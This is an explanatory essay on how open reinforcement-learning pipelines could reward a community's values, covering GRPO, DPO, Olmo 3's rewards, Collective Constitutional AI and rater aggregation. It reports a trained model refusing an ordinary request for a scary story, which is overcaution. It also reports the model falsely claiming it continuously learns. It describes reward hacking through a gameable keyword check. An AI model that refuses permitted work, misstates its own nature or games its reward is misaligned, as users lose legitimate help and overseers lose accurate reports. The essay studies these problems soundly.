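# Rewarding values rather than correct answers in open reinforcement learning pipelines

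## Why mathematics can be checked automatically and values cannot

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and adjusting it towards whatever scored higher. Developers of large language models first train a *base model* on an enormous body of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. They then use reinforcement learning as part of post-training, which turns the base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) sorts post-training into three methods: imitation of example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, where a program compares each answer with a known solution or runs the model's code through tests.

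Verifiable rewards have driven much of the recent progress in reasoning, and they work wherever someone can write a program to check the answer. This is often easy in mathematics and code. No such program can check whether a model honours a group's values, so the score has to come from another model. This can be a *reward model*, which developers train on preferences to output a number for any answer, or a *judge*, a language model that they instruct in words to score or compare answers. It is an open question whether a community with modest means can build such a score for its own values, and whether the score still tracks those values after a model has trained against it.

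### One turn of the training loop

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) describes the fixed order in which TRL, a Hugging Face training library, runs each training step. TRL draws a batch of prompts from a dataset, and the policy writes several answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. A reward function gives each answer a number, its *reward*. TRL uses the rewards to compute each answer's *advantage*, which is how much better or worse it did than some baseline. It then adjusts the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The adjusted policy writes the next answers.

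Methods differ mainly in the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the model DeepSeekMath, uses the other answers to the same prompt. Take the prompt "What is 3/8 + 1/4?" and suppose the policy's four answers are 5/8, 4/12, 1/2 and 0.625. The checking program holds the solution 5/8 and recognises 0.625 as the same number, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

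$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two correct answers slightly more probable and every token in the two wrong answers slightly less probable. A rule called clipping limits how much one update can change any of these probabilities. The training includes no demonstration of how to add fractions. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt.

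The same formula can exaggerate small differences between finer scores. If a judge gives four answers 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, the advantages are about −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the last. A difference of 0.1, which may be noise, therefore has a stronger effect than the difference between right and wrong did. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes an openly published family of models, omits the division by the standard deviation because it inflates the advantages on prompts where rewards barely vary. Without that division, the advantages are ±0.5 for the sum, and −0.025 and +0.075 for the judge's scores.

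Many descriptions of the loop add a brake. In its usual form the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset, $y$ is an answer from the policy $\pi_\theta$, $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. This *KL penalty* leaves the policy less room for *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without achieving what the reward's designers wanted to measure.

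The KL penalty has become less common. Ettinger and colleagues removed it, as others had before them, to allow freer updates, and they report that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. But programs scored about four-fifths of their training prompts, and a policy has few ways to fool a program that checks whether two fractions are equal. There is less reason to remove the penalty when the reward comes entirely from a judge's opinion.

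### Fresh answers and stored ones

In this loop, called *on-policy training*, the policy keeps producing new answers as it changes, and something has to score them. Generating the answers takes most of the time. Hugging Face estimates that, on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), a 7-billion-parameter model takes about three minutes to generate 512 answers of 2,000 tokens each, while a 32-billion-parameter model takes 3.7 hours to generate 512 answers of 32,000 tokens each. Many libraries therefore generate answers on one set of processors while training on another, so some answers come from a policy a few updates old. On-policy training matters for a values reward mainly because the reward has to score answers that nobody had seen when they built it, and training steers the policy towards whichever of those answers score highest.

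Offline training avoids this by working from a fixed collection. Its best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs only *preference pairs*: two answers to one prompt, with a record of which was the better. There is no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In the version that Ettinger and colleagues use, the policy maximises, averaged over all pairs,

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

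where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $|y|$ an answer's length in tokens, and $\sigma$ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression grows as the policy raises the probability of the chosen answer, compared with the starting model, by more than that of the rejected one.

For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the word "preference" can mislead, because no person or judge compared the two answers to a given prompt. The chosen answers came from Qwen3, a Chinese open model, in its version with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected ones came from the version with 0.6 billion. The labels therefore show only which model was bigger. This method worked well for improving ability. On one development model, DPO raised the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 72.9, while plain imitation of the same chosen answers lowered it to 64.5. Ettinger and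 colleagues conclude that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer. If that holds for values too, a community's pairs have to differ in the value at stake, and a collection of well-written answers will not be enough.

The least demanding way to use a reward involves no training. In *best-of-N*, the model writes N answers and the software keeps the one with the highest reward, so each answer the user receives takes the compute of generating N.

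### A sum and a principle

All of these methods depend on a score or a ranking, and a concrete principle shows why that is a problem for values. Second Life Project, a community of people re-entering society after long prison terms, wrote principles for its own chatbot as part of CIP's *Community Models* project. Its members worried that a therapist on a parole department's payroll may tell the parole agent what a client has said, and that the standard advice is often risky for someone who has been in prison. One of their principles was "always prioritizing legal counsel over parole officer contact".

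Suppose a man writes that he missed his curfew because the bus broke down, and asks whether to call his parole officer to explain. A programmer who wants a verifiable reward might start by scoring each answer 1 if "lawyer" appears before "parole officer" and 0 otherwise. We can test this check on four invented answers.

| Answer | Keyword check | Legal counsel first? |
|---|---|---|
| Ring a lawyer before you say anything to your parole officer. | 1 | Yes |
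| Get the legal aid clinic on the phone first. Your parole officer can wait until they have advised you. | 0 | Yes |
| Ring your parole officer now and explain about the bus. | 0 | No |
| You don't need a lawyer for this, just ring your parole officer and be honest. | 1 | No |

As with the fractions, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. This time the update makes the advice to skip the lawyer more probable and the advice to ring the legal aid clinic less probable. The software reports no error, and the average reward goes up, as it should in a healthy run.

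The programmer can add synonyms and a rule for negation, then rules for answers that mention a lawyer only as an afterthought and for questions where the principle is irrelevant, such as how to cook rice. This effort is reasonable, because programs can check more than one might expect. If a group required every answer to contain the telephone number of a legal aid clinic, a one-line script could verify it. But the policy would then earn full marks for bad advice, such as "ring your parole officer now", as long as it appended the number.

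A language-model judge handles negation and synonyms far better than the script, but it still has nothing to compare the answer with. The sum had a solution before the policy answered, and anyone who works it out again gets 5/8. The principle doesn't settle every case in the same way. If the man's conditions of release require him to report any breach within 24 hours, and it is Saturday and no lawyer picks up, two members of the group could disagree in good faith about whether "always" still applies, and a third could not show that either had made a mistake. Someone with standing in the group has to decide. Until they do, a judge that outputs 0.8 is basing that score on its own training, which is especially risky for this principle because the members wrote it out of distrust for the standard advice.

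### What an open pipeline publishes

A group that wants to add its own score to the training loop needs access to that loop. Many open models offer only the finished weights for download. In an *open pipeline*, the makers also publish the data, code and recipes, so that others can rerun the training or change a step. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a leading example. Ai2 announced it on 20 November 2025, and an improved version, Olmo 3.1, followed on 12 December. The release includes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, checkpoints from intermediate stages, the pretraining text, example answers, preference pairs, reinforcement learning prompts, training logs, and the code for training, data processing and evaluation. By contrast, Qwen3's makers have not released the base model behind their 32-billion-parameter version.

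In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire used these open materials to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and to test targeted fixes. This would be impossible with the weights alone. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) presents five smaller, fully open base models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, for researchers with limited computing power.

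Olmo 3's training recipe is public, so readers can see exactly where each reward comes from. The reinforcement learning stage of its reasoning model uses 104,869 prompts in four domains.

| Domain | Prompts | How the reward arises | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | A program compares the answer with the solution, using algebra software | 0 or 1 |
| Instruction following | 30,186 | Small programs check up to five constraints in the prompt | 1 if all hold, otherwise 0 |
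| Code | 23,110 | A program runs the answer against test cases | Share of tests passed, or 1 only if all pass |
| General chat | 21,387 | A judge scores the answer, with or without a reference answer | Between 0 and 1 |

The judge is the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with step-by-step reasoning switched off. It receives the conversation, the policy's answer and, where one exists, a reference answer. In the published prompt, Ettinger and colleagues instruct it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity, level of detail and obedience to the user's explicit constraints, then write a short explanation and give a score from 1 to 10. The policy's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the software presumably rescales the score. The advantage calculation then uses this reward in the same way as the reward for a checked mathematical answer.

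One encouraging fact for a community is that the loop already accepts a judged reward, and the judging instructions are a paragraph of English that anyone can rewrite. But the current paragraph describes a generally good answer and doesn't express anyone's values in particular. Safety, the closest thing Olmo 3 has to a stated value, has no domain of its own in the reinforcement learning stage. It enters through the example answers and through 11,881 of the 200,000 prompts for preference pairs, where the chosen answer again came from the bigger model.

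Most groups cannot afford to rerun the whole pipeline. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate cost $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went to pretraining, which a group can skip by starting from the published base model. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, warned in November 2026 that complete post-training at the frontier is also quickly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes. Changing one reward on a small model takes far less work.

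It would also not have to write the training loop, because open libraries provide one. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) lists these libraries by their stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough gauge of attention. As of 19 October 2026, ByteDance's verl ranked first among those it tracks with 23,926 stars, ahead of TRL (19,551), OpenRLHF (10,097), slime (8,686) and AReaL (5,843). Open Instruct, the library behind Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, had 3,901. Other papers from 2026 name much the same libraries. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats verl, OpenRLHF and slime as the common choices, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) counts TRL among the most widely used. TRL's star count understates its reach, because Unsloth, a fine-tuning tool with 78,250 stars, uses TRL for its reinforcement learning.

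For a small group, ease of setup may matter more than a library's popularity. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) rates the setup burden as low for TRL, which runs on a single processor, and as very high for verl, which developers have tested on models of 671 billion parameters. Hugging Face is rating its own product, but it is plausible that TRL suits small projects and verl suits large ones. In either library the reward is a replaceable component, so users can swap a program that checks fractions for a call to a judge.

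### What changes when the reward changes

A group with no reward for its values might train on mathematics anyway, hoping that a more capable model will also be a better conversational partner. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Earlier comparisons had changed the prompts and the kind of reward together, but Yin and colleagues varied them separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on sets of 5,000 prompts drawn from competition mathematics, web questions across many subjects, or open-ended chat. The reward came from either a verifier or an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores the whole answer without access to a solution. Everything else stayed essentially the same. All runs used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that gets its baseline from a second trained network, with no KL penalty.

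The evaluation used MATH500, a set of 500 problems, for mathematics and AlpacaEval 2 for conversation. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, corrected for answer length.

| Training prompts | Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 4.3 | 71.6 |
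| Mathematics | Verifier | 29.9 | 79.8 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 34.3 | 78.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 35.1 | 77.6 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 47.8 | 78.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 61.2 | 79.2 |

Training on chat produced about twice the conversational score of training on mathematics with a verifier, 61.2 against 29.9, and almost the same mathematics score, 79.2 against 79.8. Only 4.4 per cent of the chat prompts concern mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suspect that a strong reward model has learned something about correctness from the preferences it was trained on. The same pattern appeared with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, at 63.6 against 35.6, and more weakly with a small Llama model, at 35.1 against 23.3.

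The reward explains only part of the 31-point gap. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added just 4.4 points on mathematics prompts and 12.7 on web questions. The rest of the gain came with the chat prompts, where a verifier can't be used because there are no solutions to check. A reward that assesses the whole answer seems to help more when prompts leave more room for answers to differ. For Second Life Project, that would mean training on questions about curfews, parole conditions and searches, with a reward suited to them. Neither the questions nor the reward is likely to help much without the other.

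The conversational score also rose with the number of chat prompts, from 34.8 with 1,000 to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000. The larger sets also brought more training steps, so the gain could come from the extra prompts, the extra training, or both. A community group could conceivably collect a few thousand questions, since nobody has to write the answers. The computing was also inexpensive, at 20 to 27 GPU-hours per run.

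The size of the effect depends heavily on which model is the judge. The scores in the table come from Qwen2-72B-Instruct. When Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge the same models, the mathematics model's score fell to 8.9 and the chat model's to 21.9. The chat model still scored higher, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13.

Both judges scored conversational quality. AlpacaEval 2 rewards the answer a judge prefers on ordinary requests, and the judge has no charter (a written statement of the values a model should follow) to check it against. A warm, well-organised reply that sends the man with the missed curfew straight to his parole officer could easily win such a comparison. The reward model in these experiments was also trained on general preferences, and Yin and colleagues caution that such models carry the social biases of their training data, which optimisation can amplify.

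## How a group decides and records the values to be rewarded

A group has to record its values in a form that training software can use before anyone can reward them. It can write a charter of principles, such as Second Life Project's rule about legal counsel, or its members can label preference pairs.

People who had no part in writing a charter can still read it, quote it and argue with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) counts this as an advantage over training on raters' choices, which are opaque to the public. But principles are general, so people who agree on the wording may still disagree about the man who missed his curfew. A preference pair settles one such case in full detail, but the label records only which answer won, not why. A member who prefers the answer that recommends a lawyer may have chosen it for that recommendation, its friendlier tone or its shorter length.

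### A charter from a thousand Americans

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe what they believe was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. They worked at the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people who had neither read about nor discussed generative AI, because pilots without this screen had attracted spam.

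The participants used Polis, an open-source consultation tool. Polis shows one short statement at a time, and participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also submit their own statements for others to vote on. Huang and colleagues supplied 21 statements to start with and required each person to cast 30 votes before submitting one. They received 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. They then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything a charter could not bring about, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements.

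To choose among these, they used a score called *group-aware consensus*. The software first sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted, so that people who tend to vote alike end up together. Here it found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. For each statement $s$, it then estimates the probability that a random member of each group $g$ agrees, and multiplies these probabilities together:

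$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees. Huang and colleagues' cut-off was in effect 0.723. Suppose a community of 100 people with experience of parole applies the same cut-off, and its votes divide it into groups of 70 and 30. The table uses the raw share of each group that agrees.

| Principle | Bloc of 70 | Bloc of 30 | Overall | Score | In the charter? |
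|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every user with respect. | 70 agree | 30 agree | 100% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Suggest a lawyer before the parole officer. | 60 agree | 26 agree | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| Never be the first to mention a user's conviction. | 70 agree | 18 agree | 88% | 0.60 | No |
| Tell users to report a missed curfew at once. | 63 agree | 6 agree | 69% | 0.18 | No |

The last principle fails even though its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than two to one, because only a fifth of the smaller bloc supports it. If those 30 people have the strictest parole officers, the rule protects the members with the most to lose. But the rule only lets a bloc keep principles out. If the 30 badly need a principle and most of the 70 vote "pass" on it, that principle fails too.

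Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off to make the public charter comparable with Anthropic's existing one, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. With two groups, a score of 0.723 requires about 85% agreement in each, but with five it would require about 94%. A principle's chances of inclusion therefore depend partly on how many groups the software finds.

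The number of groups Polis reports may not match the real divisions among participants. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), which analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each, found that Polis reports between two and five groups whatever the real divisions are, and that participants had access to fewer than half of the statements. The exported groups can't be reproduced from the votes alone, because Polis builds each round of grouping on the previous one. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting closes. Others can do this for Huang and colleagues' study, which published its anonymised votes and code. A community could also compare the charters it would get with two, three and four groups before adopting one.

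*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The table shows that it is stricter than a simple majority, but the objection holds for people outvoted within their own group. With two groups, a principle can be adopted and applied to everyone even if about 15% of each group does not agree with it.

### From votes to a trained model

The finished charter has 75 principles. It shares about half of its concepts with Anthropic's charter but puts more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Agreement was high overall, with a median score of 0.70 across all 275 statements. The statements dropped for lack of consensus included two opposites, one putting the common good above individual preferences and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. The charter therefore has no principle on this conflict,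 but users will still ask questions that involve it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in leaving the model to weigh conflicting principles.

In Constitutional AI, a language model compares two answers under a principle, and these comparisons help supply the training signal. The researchers therefore had to reword each statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The charter is thus also used to produce preference labels, which a model assigns.

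Two models were trained in the same way, except that one used the public charter and the other used Anthropic's. They scored about the same on a broad knowledge test (72.3% and 72.4%) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out information. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant one in harmlessness, in favour of the model trained on Anthropic's charter. So public input did no obvious damage, but none of these tests measured whether the model followed its charter.

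Some individual answers suggest that it did, occasionally in ways the voters may not have wanted. One principle reads "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, while the other model wrote one. Another principle favours answers that indicate learning from mistakes. Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was "designed to continuously learn and improve", although several other principles in the charter call for truthfulness. People who agree that an AI should not be scary may be thinking of the AI itself, not the stories it writes. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour so they can see what an abstract principle would do.

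### Charters that members wrote and seldom used

The Community Models project was CIP's attempt to make this process available to any group. It still used Polis and group-aware consensus. CIP focuses on three of the project's partner communities. Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a model that could explain it in Sinhala, Tamil and English, with local examples and attention to Sri Lankan data protection law. Nigerian digital influencers wanted a model that would warn about ethical red lines and suggest local solutions before outside ones. The third community, Second Life Project, had a charter that covered legal counsel, the behaviour of parole officers and the psychological after-effects of long imprisonment.

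Community Models applied these charters each time a member asked a question, rather than during training. The model analysed the question against the charter, drafted an answer, evaluated the draft against the principles and revised it. (Other projects, such as the Swiss AI Charter, have used a written charter in training.) Applying the charter to each question suits a small group, which can change a principle without retraining, although every answer takes several steps of computation. Because the project never trained a policy against the charters, it provides no evidence about how well they would work as a reward.

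All three communities finished their charters and deployed the resulting chatbots, but their members hardly used them. CIP offers several explanations, based on its observations and conversations with the groups. Anyone can steer a personal chatbot with a well-worded request, so a shared charter adds little. Most people use AI alone, and a community-shaped model appeals less when ChatGPT seems more useful. Members also tended to propose abstract values before identifying a concrete need. CIP concludes that collective charters belong in systems that individuals cannot adjust, such as a school district's tutoring software or a court's case-management tools.

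Low use does not show that the charters were wrong, but it suggests that asking members which questions existing chatbots get wrong would be a better starting point, and CIP recommends this to later projects. A group that plans to train a model could also use those questions as training prompts. Yin and colleagues found in their experiments that the choice of training prompts mattered at least as much as the choice of reward.

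### Why the answers on offer matter

A group that starts from bad answers is already close to labelling preference pairs. But the labels can only express a value if the answers differ on that value. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every reply is secular, a religious member can only pick the best-worded one, and the data will contain a preference about wording rather than about faith.

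Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday prompts. For each prompt, participants chose among a default reply from a Llama model and three prepared answers, one for each end of a value dimension and one in between. The main dimensions were secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security. Within every country, preferences varied widely on both dimensions. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their average scores were both secular and self-expressive, compared with only 41% of people's preference scores.

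The usual way to collect answers for comparison is to sample several from a model independently. Only 15% of sets of four collected this way contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. Making the sampling more random did not reliably raise these shares. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival values.

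They then tested whether models could learn the difference through training. A GPT-4o judge labelled the pairs according to one chosen value, such as traditional over secular, and they trained Llama models on these labels with several methods, including DPO and GRPO. Models trained on independently sampled answers beat the originals on that value about as often as expected by chance, while those trained on deliberately varied answers won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. One model instructed to vary its answers did much better than 21 models sampled independently. Because the same judge labelled the data and scored the outcome, the experiment shows that the varied pairs contained a difference that models could learn, but not that people who hold those values would like the resulting models.

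The Olmo 3 results on contrast within pairs gave a hint of this problem. If a base model tells everyone who missed curfew to contact their parole officer, Second Life Project's members could label thousands of its answers without expressing their principle about lawyers. Asking the model for answers that reflect diverse values may not be enough, because a general model's answers may not account for the risk that a therapist will report to the parole department. For such questions, members may need to write one of the two answers themselves.

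Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so users can see how opinion divides on a single question. For 44% of comparisons, the labellers also explained their choice in their own words, which records some of the reasons that a label alone leaves out.

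### Who rates, on what scale, and what happens to disagreement

Even with well-chosen answers, the organisers have to decide who labels them and how to combine the labels. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, varied these choices and measured the effects. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Raters of the same answer disagreed in 85.3% of cases.

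Some of the disagreement was between social groups. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. Ali and colleagues then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings separately and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035, and training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, which they report as about 5 percentage points. The choice of raters therefore affects the model, though less than the survey might suggest.

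The way they recorded and combined the ratings had larger effects. The next table shows changes in toxicity compared with the untrained model. The comparison of ways to combine ratings used the five-point scale.

| Design choice | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
| Average of the ratings for each answer | −0.229 |
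| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's verdict | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than a majority vote and six times better than requiring full agreement. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, since each answer had about three raters. But averaging, which like majority voting leaves one rating per answer, did nearly as well. Majority voting seems to lose the degree of concern, because it treats an answer that two people find harmless and one finds very toxic the same as an answer that nobody minds. Some reward models can include this kind of disagreement in the score itself.

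These numbers measure how far toxicity fell as rated by one commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with expert reviewers 85% of the time when Ali and colleagues checked it. They do not show how faithfully a model reflects the people who rated the answers. If a group's values do not match GPT-4o-mini's toxicity ratings, a different method could work best for that group.

### Whose judgement the labels carry

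Whether to keep disagreement also depends on what the raters are there to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for, so the designers can overrule them, check their labels against the designers' own and treat disagreement as noise. OpenAI worked this way on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, and used agreement with its researchers to select labellers. Under *evidence*, raters know something the designers don't about the facts or about what their community thinks. Under *authority*, raters decide the matter because they represent the people affected, and the designers have agreed to accept their decisions, so removing raters for unusual views would defeat the purpose of having them represent others.

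A single conversation about a missed curfew can involve all three kinds of question. Whether the man must report it within 24 hours is a legal fact, so a parole lawyer's answer is better evidence than a vote. Whether "ex-offender" is insulting depends on what members think, so the organisers should ask a representative sample and keep the percentages. Reasonable members differ on whether waiting for a lawyer is worth the risk when the rules are unclear, and it is hard to see who else has the standing to settle that. Coyne recommends a separate labelling process for each kind of question. This takes more work, and Coyne concedes that someone still has to decide how much each process counts towards the final reward.

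Organisers who announce that members have authority and then discard labels they dislike appear to hand over responsibility while keeping control, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering". Coyne thinks Collective Constitutional AI probably combines authority with evidence, because a representative public chose the principles and a model interpreted them. Its researchers still moderated the statements, merged similar ones and set the cut-off. They documented these steps and declined to claim that their participants spoke for the whole US public.

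*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording disagreement in the charter itself. The proposal is meant for national AI models, with Denmark as the example. Each provision would be labelled *settled*, *contested* or *underdetermined*. A provision is settled if nobody raises a material objection after deliberation. It is contested if a disagreement survives informed discussion, comes from an identifiable section of the community and concerns values rather than facts. The charter then prints the minority's wording beside the main one, with equal standing. A provision is underdetermined if the drafters deliberately leave it open, for instance because the law differs between places.

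Second Life Project's principle could be recorded as settled for most questions, contested where a parole condition sets a short deadline for reporting, and underdetermined where state rules differ. Group-aware consensus would have dropped a contested version without keeping a record of it, as it did the two statements on liberty and the common good. A written dissent gives people a starting point for the next revision and lets outsiders see whether the same people lose every time.

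A contested provision does not by itself determine the reward used in training. Beltoft and colleagues leave whoever trains or deploys the model to decide how it should handle the disagreement. The model could present both positions, follow the main wording unless a particular setting calls for the other, or refer the question to a person. Each option would need a different reward, because an answer that earns full marks for setting out both sides would lose marks under a rule that favours one.

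### Members who vote strategically

All these methods work best when people report their views honestly. There is little direct evidence of manipulation on Polis, though Gelauff excluded two of 271 conversations over concerns about vote integrity. There is more evidence from Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections to posts on X. The system publishes a correction only when people who usually disagree both rate it helpful, which is close to group-aware consensus, although it calculates agreement differently from Polis. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) analysed real Community Notes ratings and found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold for publication. In the simulations of *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a fifth of raters acting together could block every helpful note of one political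 leaning. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) adds that nobody has worked out formally what such systems guarantee, so their properties have to be found by testing.

In the invented vote above, a single newcomer could change the result. The principle about suggesting a lawyer passed with a score of 0.743. Suppose a newcomer votes against it but votes like the smaller bloc on everything else, so the software places them in that bloc. Support there falls to 26 of 31, the score falls to 0.719, and the principle fails. The same vote in the larger bloc would have lowered the score only to 0.732, and the principle would still have passed. One vote is more likely to change the result when groups are small and margins are narrow, so a community would do well to review any principle within a vote or two of the cut-off.

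Beltoft and colleagues simulated attacks on their proposal. In the simulation, 1,000 citizens suggest and dispute provisions, and a 50-seat committee decides. The process withstood attackers who proposed harmful provisions as long as they made up no more than 55% of citizens, and attackers who flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement up to 80%. Both figures assume that model developers hold half the seats and are all honest. When at least three-quarters of citizens were attackers, the median share of harmless provisions was 100% with developers in three-quarters of the seats, 58% with developers in half and zero with developers in a quarter. These results offer little reassurance to a community that wants its own charter because it distrusts the developers.

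Labellers can also misreport their preferences to influence the result. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods for combining different people's preferences can reward misreporting, and that in the worst case a single strategic labeller can ruin the result for everyone. With $k$ labellers, any method that removes this incentive entirely can end up $k$ times worse for the group than the best policy because, by a classic voting theorem, it must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

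A partial remedy is to estimate a separate reward for each labeller and take the median for each feature, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. Suppose nine members don't care whether an answer recommends a particular law firm, and a tenth, who works there, labels as if it mattered enormously. If the estimated weights are nine zeros and a 10, the average is 1 and the policy learns to advertise the firm, whereas the median is 0. The proof assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that everyone labels a wide enough range of answers, and a small group may not meet the second condition. The median also removes a lone member's preference whether it is self-interested or sincere. If the tenth member is the only wheelchair user and the feature is whether an answer mentions step-free access, the median is still 0.

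## Reward models trained on comparisons between answers

From a few thousand labelled pairs, a reward model learns to score answers that no member has seen.

### From a pair to a score

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, whose last layer gives a probability to every possible next token. They swap that layer for one that outputs a single number, so the model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. To make the score meaningful, they use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. In the version that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give, the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on the two scores $r$:

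$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Suppose the man with the missed curfew gets two answers. The model scores the one that recommends a lawyer at 1.2 and the one that recommends the parole officer at 0.2. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that 73% of labellers would choose the lawyer. Training compares this prediction with the label through the loss

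$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are again the chosen and rejected answers. If the labeller chose the lawyer, the loss is 0.31. If not, it is 1.31. The pull on the gap equals the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so labels that contradict the model change it most. Developers usually adjust the whole network this way, but they can also train just the new layer. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model made like that, from a set of about 700,000 pairs.

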